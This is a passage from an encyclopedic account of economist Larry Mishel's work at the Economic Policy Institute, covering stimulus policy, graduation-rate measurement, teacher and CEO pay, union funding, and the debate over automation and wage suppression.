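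### The argument over a second stimulus

In February 2009 Congress passed the Recovery Act, a package of tax cuts and spending worth about $787 billion. Mishel thought it had helped to end the recession but was too small. In its *American Jobs Plan* of December 2009, EPI proposed spending about $400 billion in one year on aid to states, school repairs, unemployment benefits, a tax credit for hiring and direct public employment. EPI estimated that the plan would create at least 4.6 million jobs.

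The plan assumed that the economy had a lot of unused capacity. Interest rates were already near zero, so the Federal Reserve had little room to cut them further, and households were paying off debts. In those conditions, government spending mostly employs people who would otherwise be unemployed. In a healthy economy, it would compete with private firms for workers and loans.

President Obama appointed a commission on the deficit in February 2010, and other center-left think tanks followed him in focusing on the issue. Mishel did not, and told The Intercept in 2017 that he was proud of it. Those who focused on the deficit worried that federal debt was rising quickly, and that lenders might demand higher interest rates if the government had no plan to control it.

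Events mostly supported Mishel, as unemployment peaked at 10 percent in October 2009 and was still about 8 percent at the start of 2013, while the government continued to borrow at very low interest rates. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Recovery Act had raised employment by 1.4 to 3.3 million in the second quarter of 2010. By comparison, EPI's figure of 4.6 million jobs from a smaller package looks optimistic. Congress passed other measures, including a payroll tax cut at the end of 2010, but it never passed the large program of investment and public hiring that EPI wanted.

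### How many students finish high school

Mishel also led EPI's education research. His main dispute there, like the one over manufacturing output, was about whether a widely quoted statistic measured what people thought it did.

In the early 2000s many reports said that almost a third of American students, and about half of Black and Hispanic students, failed to finish high school. Christopher Swanson of the Urban Institute, in *Who Graduates? Who Doesn't?* (2004), put the rate for the class of 2001 at 68 percent. Jay Greene of the Manhattan Institute got a similar figure. Both used the Common Core of Data, the Education Department's annual count of enrollment and diplomas. These counts do not follow individual students, so Swanson estimated the chance of graduating by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage:

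graduation rate = (10th graders ÷ 9th graders) × (11th graders ÷ 10th graders) × (12th graders ÷ 11th graders) × (diplomas ÷ 12th graders)

The first three fractions compare enrollment in one grade with enrollment in the grade below it a year earlier. The error comes from ninth grade, which students repeat more often than any other. Suppose 1,000 students start high school every year, 100 of them take ninth grade twice, and 800 of the 1,000 graduate. The true rate is 80 percent. But ninth grade has 1,100 students each year, including the 100 repeaters. If enrollment is steady, the middle terms cancel and the formula gives 800 ÷ 1,100, or 73 percent. Black and Hispanic students repeated the grade more often, which made the error larger for them.

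Mishel and Joydeep Roy made this criticism in *Rethinking High School Graduation Rates and Trends* (2006) and used surveys of people instead. They preferred the National Education Longitudinal Study, which followed a sample of 1988's eighth graders until 2000 and checked their school transcripts. In this group, 82 percent of all students earned a regular diploma, and the rate was 74 percent for both Black and Hispanic students.

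Surveys tend to overstate high school completion. The Current Population Survey leaves out prisoners, and its usual measure of completion includes people who passed the GED, an equivalency test for those who left school early. GED holders generally earn less than people with diplomas. The official completion rate, which counted them as graduates, was about 88 percent. Mishel and Roy tried to adjust the survey's data for both problems. The longitudinal study avoided the GED problem, but it initially excluded some students who could not complete its questionnaires because of a disability or limited English.

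James Heckman, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, and Paul LaFontaine then examined all the main sources using consistent definitions in *The American High School Graduation Rate* (2010). They found that the sources largely agreed once the errors were corrected. The graduation rate had peaked at about 80 percent around 1970 and had since fallen by 4 or 5 percentage points. The table gives the estimates, in percent, for somewhat different years.

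| | All students | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swanson, from enrollment | 68 | 50 | 53 |
| Mishel and Roy, from the longitudinal study | 82 | 74 | 74 |
| Heckman and LaFontaine | about 75 | about 65 | about 65 |

Mishel and Roy were right that ninth-grade enrollment made the popular figures too low, and Heckman and LaFontaine agreed. Mishel and Roy's own estimates of the level were less accurate, since later ones fall roughly halfway between theirs and Swanson's. They were probably also wrong that the racial gap had narrowed considerably over several decades; Heckman and LaFontaine found no convergence in 35 years. Much of the apparent progress came from counting GEDs and from leaving out prisoners, many of them young Black men who had not finished school.

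States have since begun to follow each ninth grader individually. The first national rate on that basis, for 2010–11, was 79 percent.

### Teachers' pay

In 2004 EPI published its first study of teachers' pay, *How Does Teacher Pay Compare?*, which Mishel wrote with Sylvia Allegretto and Sean Corcoran. Later updates compare the weekly wages of public school teachers with those of other college graduates of similar age, education and location. They use weekly pay because most teachers have the summer off. EPI reported that teachers earned 21.4 percent less in 2018, a record at the time. Teachers also have better benefits, and including them reduced the gap to 13.1 percent.

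Andrew Biggs of AEI and Jason Richwine of the Heritage Foundation objected in 2011 that this kind of comparison undercounts pensions, retiree health insurance and job security. They also argued that a degree in education is not equivalent to other degrees, because teachers score lower on tests of cognitive skill than other graduates. If teachers were badly underpaid, those who left should earn more elsewhere, but Biggs and Richwine found that they took a small pay cut on average. This is a serious objection, though people who leave teaching may not be typical of those who stay, and some leave for easier jobs. The objection is also less useful for explaining why the gap grew. Allegretto's update for 2023 put the weekly wage gap at 26.6 percent.

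### Chief executives and their workers

EPI's annual comparison of chief executives' pay with that of ordinary workers probably got more press coverage than anything else it published under Mishel, apart from the productivity chart. The comparison covers the 350 largest public companies by revenue. For each company, EPI divides the chief executive's pay by the annual compensation of production and nonsupervisory workers in the company's main industry, and then averages the results. The ratio was about 20 in 1965 and 271 in 2016. EPI later reported 320 for 2019 and 351 for 2020.

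The CEO-to-worker pay ratio depends heavily on how stock is counted. EPI's headline figure counts options when executives cash them in and shares when they vest. If a board grants shares worth $10 million and they are worth $20 million when they vest, EPI counts $20 million. Other researchers count the $10 million, because that is what the board decided to pay. EPI also publishes a ratio calculated this way, which for 2020 was 203 instead of 351. Using the median company instead of the average also gives a lower figure, since a few very large payouts raise the average.

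The lowest estimates of the CEO-to-worker pay ratio cover a different group of executives. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys more than 200,000 chief executives, most of them at organizations far smaller than the 350 companies EPI studies. They earned about $194,000 on average in 2016, roughly four times the average worker's pay. The average shows that EPI's ratio doesn't describe chief executives in general, but it is little help in judging pay at large corporations.

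Economists also disagree about whether the pay is deserved. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier argued in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008) that competition for talent can explain it. If the best available manager would raise a company's value by 0.1 percent more than the next best, that difference is worth $10 million at a $10 billion company and $60 million at a $60 billion one. The value of large American companies and the pay of their chief executives both rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003.

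Bivens and Mishel replied in 2013 that chief executives' pay had grown faster than that of the rest of the top 0.1 percent of earners, who should also have gained from a general rise in the price of talent. They concluded that executives were using their influence over boards to get more pay than companies needed to offer. Steven Kaplan, at the University of Chicago, countered that hedge fund managers and executives of private companies had done just as well, although they bargain with owners who have a strong incentive to hold pay down.

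Gabaix and Landier's explanation does not fit the 1950s and 1960s well. Companies also grew quickly then, but Carola Frydman and Raven Saks found that executive pay barely responded. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that oil executives got raises when the world oil price rose, an increase they could not have caused. So executives are not simply paid what they add to the company, although nobody has shown how much of the 351-to-1 pay ratio is excess.

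### Union money and research independence

Richard Trumka, president of the AFL-CIO, chaired EPI's board during the later part of Mishel's presidency. In 2016 the directors also included Mary Kay Henry of the Service Employees International Union, Leo Gerard of the Steelworkers and Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates left-leaning nonprofits, called the effects of union funding and control on EPI's findings "predictable". The anti-union blog Labor Pains described EPI as essentially the research arm of the largest unions, and counted more than $1.8 million in payments from them in 2011, when EPI's total revenue was $5.8 million.

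The Economic Policy Institute answers that its authors alone are responsible for their conclusions and have the final say, that reviewers inside and outside the organization read its publications, and that foundations give more than unions do. It also lists donors of $500 or more, although they can ask to remain anonymous. Dean Baker objected when National Public Radio called EPI "labor backed". Baker pointed out that NPR never described the Peter Peterson Foundation, which campaigns against deficits, as backed by Wall Street. (That foundation was itself an EPI donor in 2021.)

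Neither side's argument is much evidence of whether a particular finding is correct. Most of EPI's numbers come from public data, so critics such as Winship and Strain could recalculate them. Union money is more likely to influence which questions EPI studies. Teachers' pay is an obvious example, since both national teachers' unions were among its largest donors in 2021. Kuttner, who also sat on EPI's board, wrote that it "simply does not make mistakes". Heckman and LaFontaine's work suggests otherwise, but it also shows that EPI had found a real error in figures that most people accepted.

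### Thea Lee takes over

EPI announced in 2017 that Mishel would step down at the end of the year. He described himself to The Intercept as "EPI 2.0" and Jeff Faux as "1.0." The board unanimously chose Thea Lee to succeed Mishel. Lee was deputy chief of staff at the AFL-CIO and had been EPI's trade economist from 1991 to 1997. John Schmitt, a former co-author of the data book, became vice president.

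He left in a fairly good mood, even though Congress was about to pass a large corporate tax cut. In an interview that December, republished by Workplace Fairness as *Lifelong Wage Warrior Larry Mishel Takes On Trump’s Tax Scam*, he said that corporate Democrats no longer controlled the party's agenda and that its policymakers had moved toward EPI's positions. He was staying on as a senior economist, without having to raise funds, and wanted to explain how wages had been suppressed.

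## The dispute over automation and Mishel's work since 2017

When Mishel began studying wages at EPI, many economists were coming to see technology as the main cause of rising inequality. He argued against this view for about thirty years. The cause of inequality matters for policy because better education helps if workers lack skills, but does much less if they have lost bargaining power.

### The case for technology

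According to the theory of skill-biased technological change, new technology widens pay gaps by raising demand for educated workers faster than their supply grows. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Unpacking Skill Bias*, trace it to Jan Tinbergen, who in 1974 described a race between technology and education. Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy gave the model its usual form in 1992:

growth of college premium = (growth of relative demand for graduates − growth of their relative supply) ÷ σ

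The college premium is how much more graduates earn than similar people who stopped at high school, and σ measures how easily employers can replace one group with the other. Economists have to infer demand for graduates from wages and the number of graduates. Suppose σ is 1.6, the relative supply of graduates grows 2 percent a year and the premium grows 1 percent. Relative demand for graduates must then be growing 3.6 percent a year. If the premium stops growing, estimated demand growth falls to 2 percent.

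The model fit the 1980s well. College completion had slowed, computers were spreading, and people with more education pulled ahead at every level. But after about 1987, the gap between the median wage and the 10th-percentile wage (the 50/10 gap) stopped growing, while the gap between the top and the middle kept widening.

David Autor, an economist at MIT, and several colleagues revised the theory to account for this. Computers are good at tasks that follow explicit rules, such as bookkeeping, filing and repetitive factory work, and many jobs built around such tasks paid middling wages. Computers make managers and doctors more productive but cannot easily replace cleaners and cooks. Employment should therefore grow at the top and bottom of the pay scale and shrink in the middle, a pattern called job polarization. If wages follow demand, middle-wage workers should lose ground to both higher-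 and lower-paid workers, as they did in the 1990s.

### Whether technology's effect had sped up

Mishel and Jared Bernstein tested the original theory in papers published in 1994 and 1998. Employers had adopted new machines throughout the twentieth century, often without any rise in inequality, so technology could explain the rise after 1979 only if its effect on the demand for skills had grown. Using industry data on technology and on workers' education and pay, they did not find a larger effect in the 1980s than in the 1970s.

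In 1997 they and John Schmitt added evidence from the wage data. The gap between median and 10th-percentile wages had been stable or falling for a decade, when it should have kept growing if technology was leaving unskilled workers behind. Between 1989 and 1995, real wages were flat or falling for the bottom 80 percent of men and the bottom 70 percent of women, a far larger group than the unskilled.

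The evidence on the 50/10 gap has held up best. David Card and John DiNardo raised the same problem in 2002, and Autor and his colleagues later gave it as a reason for revising the theory. The argument about acceleration is weaker, because a new kind of technology could affect wages differently even if technical change overall was no faster.

### Jobs and wages by occupation

In *Don't Blame the Robots*, Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt (2013) turned to the revised theory. It holds only if computers change the demand for tasks, and this changes how many people work in each occupation, then what those occupations pay, and finally the overall distribution of wages. Autor and others had shown that jobs and wages both polarized in the 1990s, but had not closely examined the step between them. If demand for clerks is falling, for example, their share of employment and their relative pay should both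 fall.

The authors tested this with the Current Population Survey, which has data for every year, while most earlier work used the census taken every ten years. In the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s, they found little or no relationship between changes in an occupation's share of employment and changes in its pay. They also found that a large and growing part of the increase in inequality was among people in the same detailed occupation.

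The timing also did not fit the automation explanation, because middle-wage occupations had been shrinking since the 1950s, through decades of both rising and falling inequality. Schmitt wrote for CEPR that such a steady trend was a poor explanation for changes in inequality. The share of employment in service jobs such as cleaning and food preparation grew by only 2.1 percentage points between 1979 and 2007. Most of that growth came after 2000, when wages in those jobs were falling. Their wages had risen in the late 1990s, when their share of employment was flat.

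In the 2000s only low-wage occupations expanded, so there was no polarization. This result is secure because the census data show it as well. The result for the 1980s is less secure. The Current Population Survey shows low-wage jobs growing while their pay fell, which contradicts the theory, but in the census data low-wage jobs grew least, as the theory would suggest. The paper addressed whether the mix of jobs explained wages but took no position on whether computers had changed that mix.

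### Autor's replies

Autor was the paper's discussant at the American Economic Association's January 2013 meeting, according to CEPR's *David Autor Discovers the Rebirth of Middle Skill Jobs*. Adam Davidson described a public exchange between Autor and Mishel in a New York Times Magazine column, which the blog Slackfeed (2013) appears to have reposted. Mishel said that the change came around 1978, when politicians of both parties began to think of Americans as consumers instead of workers. President Carter deregulated airlines, trucking and railroads, and Congress declined to strengthen labor law. Autor answered that there was plenty of evidence for technology's role and that computers were different from earlier machines.

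Autor conceded more in a 2014 paper for the Federal Reserve conference at Jackson Hole. He wrote that in the 2000s the U-shaped pattern of job growth had come to look like "a downward ramp", and that he would not generally expect polarized employment to produce polarized wages "except in tight labor markets". Almost anyone can work as a cleaner or kitchen worker, so displaced clerks who apply for these jobs hold wages down even as employment grows. Lynch, who discussed the paper at the conference, found Autor's argument compelling but repeated some of the criticisms in *Don't Blame the Robots*.

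Mishel welcomed the paper the same day in *Broadening Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn’t Present in the United States*, a post for EPI. He objected that the supply of displaced workers could not explain inequality within an occupation. But he overstated how far Autor's views had moved toward his own. Two of the statements he quoted as Autor's findings are word-for-word headings from *Don't Blame the Robots*. Autor still held that computers had "strongly contributed to employment polarization", and in a 2020 interview he named education and technology as causes of slow wage growth, alongside trade and weaker protections for workers.

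### The 2017 reply on robots

In 2017 Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University published a study of industrial robots that compared local labor markets between 1990 and 2007. They found that employment and wages did worse where more people worked in industries that were adopting robots, and used a model of trade between regions to estimate a national loss of 360,000 to 670,000 jobs. In *The zombie robot argument lurches on*, Mishel and Bivens (2017) replied that neither the study nor the wider data supported the alarm in the press.

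Mishel and Bivens accepted Acemoglu and Restrepo's local estimates as high quality but thought the national loss was small, since even the upper estimate was about 40,000 jobs a year. Acemoglu and Restrepo had found that trade with China eliminated three times as many jobs as robots did, and Mishel and Bivens calculated that in the 2000s it eliminated four times as many. Other investment in information technology had a neutral or positive effect on local employment. The national estimate also depended on a model that assumed competitive labor markets and full employment in both 1990 and 2007.

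Mishel and Bivens then looked for signs of automation in the economy as a whole. If machines were replacing workers faster, productivity and investment should have grown faster too. The table gives average annual growth in percent.

| | 1947–73 | 1973–95 | 1995–2002 | 2002–07 | 2007–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity | 3.3 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| All capital | 3.9 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
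| Computer hardware | 10.6 | 12.9 | 15.6 | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| Software | no data | 16.4 | 16.3 | 6.5 | 4.2 |

Typical wages grew well when productivity grew quickly, in 1947–73 and the late 1990s, and poorly in most of the years when it grew slowly. The share of employment that shifted between occupations also fell, from about 13 percent in the 1970s to 6 percent in the 2000s.

This is good evidence against a general surge in automation before 2016. It is weaker evidence about wages because a machine can replace many workers while saving their employer very little. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation and give self-checkout machines as an example. They described their national estimate as a first step and warned that losses could be much larger if robots spread as experts predicted.

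The dispute also brought Mishel back to the manufacturing statistics he had studied in 1988. Many economists blamed automation for the loss of factory jobs after 2000 because output had kept growing with fewer workers. In *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, Susan Houseman (2018) of the Upjohn Institute found that most of this growth came from computers and electronics, where statisticians count better products as more output. Without that industry, manufacturing output grew less than half as fast as the private economy between 1979 and 2000. Houseman found strong evidence that trade had reduced factory employment in the 2000s and little evidence that automation had. She thanked Mishel, among others, for advice.

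### Bivens and the causes of wage suppression

Josh Bivens joined EPI in 2002. He had a doctorate from the New School for Social Research and had taught at Roosevelt University, and his early work was on globalization. His book *Failure by Design*, whose title Mishel often borrowed as a phrase, argued that policy had produced the economy's poor results for most workers. He was EPI's director of research by 2021 and later became its chief economist.

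When Mishel left the presidency, he planned to research wage suppression, and that research appeared in May 2021. In *Identifying the policy levers generating wage suppression and wage inequality*, Mishel and Bivens (2021) tried to explain why productivity had grown 56 percent between 1979 and 2017 while median compensation had grown only 13 percent. They used the same price index for both, so the 43-point gap excludes the price differences in their 2015 work. They added up estimates of each cause's effect on the median wage, taken mostly from other research. The table groups these estimates by cause, and each share of the gap is the effect divided by 43.

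| Cause | Effect on median wage, percent | Share of gap, percent | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| High unemployment | −10.0 | 23.3 | Past relation between unemployment and wage growth |
| Weaker collective bargaining | −7.9 | 18.4 | Model that includes effects on nonunion pay |
| Globalization | −5.6 | 13.0 | Estimate for workers without a four-year degree |
| Changes in corporate structure | −5.65 | 13.1 | Study of listed companies, plus a rough calculation |
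| Noncompete agreements | −2.25 | 5.2 | Early research |
| Weaker labor standards | −1.3 | 3.0 | Overtime and misclassification only |
| Unexplained | | 24.0 | |

Mishel and Bivens thought the effects of unemployment, bargaining and globalization were the best measured. The bargaining figure comes from an unpublished analysis using a model by the economists Nicole Fortin, Thomas Lemieux and Neil Lloyd. About half of it is the direct loss of union pay, and the rest is the effect on nonunion workers, whose employers no longer have to match union wages. An estimate by Stansbury and Summers supports the figure for the direct loss. The globalization figure is close to an estimate by Autor and two co-authors. However, it describes workers without a degree, while Mishel and Bivens applied it to the median of all workers.

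The estimated effect of unemployment on wages depends heavily on the target rate. Unemployment averaged 6.3 percent over the period, and they estimated what wages would have been at 5.5 percent. Lowering the target to 5 percent raises their estimate of the gain in median wages from 10 to 18.3 percent, and this change alone would raise the share of the gap explained from 76 to 95 percent.

The corporate estimates are the least certain. Mishel and Bivens used "fissuring" to mean companies moving work such as cleaning and security to contractors. They assumed that 15 percent of jobs had moved this way and paid 15 percent less, which gives 2.25 percent. They called this figure speculative. The other 3.4 percent is for the effect of large buyers, such as Walmart, forcing down suppliers' prices. The two estimates partly overlap. But Mishel and Bivens also left out several causes they could not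 measure, including wage theft, forced arbitration and agreements between employers not to hire each other's workers.

The minimum wage has no effect in the table because few median workers earn close to it, but it matters much more for low-wage workers. The wage at the 10th percentile fell 2.1 percent over the period, and Mishel and Bivens estimated that the falling real value of the minimum wage had lowered that wage by 16.7 percent.

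### Zero for automation

Mishel and Bivens concluded that automation had no effect on the median wage after 1995. Their main evidence was that the college premium grew 1 percent a year from 1979 to 2000 but only 0.13 percent a year from 2000 to 2019. Over the same periods, annual growth in the gap between the median and 95th-percentile wages rose from 0.76 to 1 percent, so the college premium could hardly explain why the gap was widening faster.

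This objection to the simple college model is strong, but it does not justify a figure of zero. Their premium covers only people whose education ended with a bachelor's degree, so it excludes the growing rewards for advanced degrees. Autor, Goldin and Katz estimated in 2020 that pay gaps by education explained 38 percent of the growth in wage inequality between 2000 and 2017, down from 75 percent in 1980–2000.

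Mishel and Bivens also made no estimate for 1979–95, when the premium was growing fastest and the case for technology as a cause was strongest. They left those years blank in their detailed results, but their summary lists automation's contribution as zero for all of 1979–2017. A shorter account of the research, *The Productivity-Median Compensation Gap in the United States*, appeared that fall in the *International Productivity Monitor*.

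### Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2022 estimate

Acemoglu and Restrepo reached a very different conclusion in *Econometrica* in 2022. They divided workers into 500 groups by characteristics such as education, age and sex, and estimated how much of each group's work automation had taken over. The estimate was high if many of the group's members had done routine jobs in industries where labor's share of income later fell. They found that groups with high estimates had much worse wage growth, and that automation accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in pay differences between groups from 1980 to 2016.

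They anticipated some of Mishel's objections. The result barely changed when they accounted for declining unions and companies' market power, and it held when they measured automation through robots, specialized machinery and software. Because much of the automation was only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaced, they did not expect it to produce fast productivity growth.

Mishel's published answer is mainly the case he and Bivens had made in 2021. They argued that theories of automation do little to explain the rapid growth in pay of the top 1 percent, and that about 60 percent of the growth in wage inequality was among people with the same level of education. ITIF (2021), a think tank that promotes innovation, made a similar case against Acemoglu. It noted that pay gaps began to widen around 1981, as unions were weakening and the minimum wage stagnated, and that automation had been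 faster in the 1950s and 1960s, when inequality fell.

The two estimates measure different things. Acemoglu and Restrepo explain why some groups' pay grew faster than others', while Mishel and Bivens explain why median pay grew more slowly than productivity. Automation and weak bargaining power could both matter, since a worker whom a machine can replace is in a poor position to ask for a raise. But the 2022 results are hard to reconcile with automation having no effect.

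### Unions, Uber and employment contracts

In 2020 Mishel also addressed the possible objection that technology and trade had weakened the unions in the first place. He and his coauthors, Lynn Rhinehart, a former general counsel of the AFL-CIO, and the historian Lane Windham, found that automation and globalization explained less than a fifth of the decline in private-sector collective bargaining. They attributed most of the decline to employers' opposition and to labor law that did little to restrain it.

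Mishel wrote several pieces about the ride-hailing company Uber. In 2018 he calculated that its drivers kept $11.77 an hour after the company's fees and vehicle expenses. This was equivalent to a wage of $9.21 after allowing for the taxes and benefits an employer would normally pay. The next year he criticized the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board for treating drivers as independent contractors, who have no legal right to unionize. He also wrote about a British case in which the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber's drivers were "workers", a category with a right to the minimum wage and paid holidays but fewer protections than employees.

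Mishel's work on employment contracts was part of EPI's Unequal Power project. American law often treats an employment contract as a bargain between equals, because either side can refuse it. Mishel argued that the two sides are rarely equal when jobs are scarce, since losing a job usually hurts a worker much more than losing one worker hurts a company. The project's funders included the foundation of Nick Hanauer, a venture capitalist who wrote an article with Mishel for The Hill about the 2021 findings.

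### Since the 2021 paper

Mishel stayed at the Economic Policy Institute (EPI) after he left the presidency, and was a distinguished fellow by 2021. An April 2024 EPI staff list gives his title as emeritus fellow, although the biography below it still has "distinguished fellow." His most recent reported public appearance was at the memorial session for William Spriggs in January 2026.

Mishel does not appear to have commented publicly on the current generation of AI. In a 2017 report, he and Bivens argued that there was little reason to expect future automation to cause mass unemployment or greater inequality, but the report's data ended in 2016.

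EPI has taken a position on AI without Mishel. In *The pressing threat to workers isn’t AI, it’s unbalanced employer power*, it said that AI was unlikely to be a direct threat to wages and employment. In its notes for an event on May 7, 2026, it described direct studies of AI's effects on young workers and technology jobs as "fairly neutral" and suggested that there was also some "AI-washing", or blaming AI for job cuts that have other causes.
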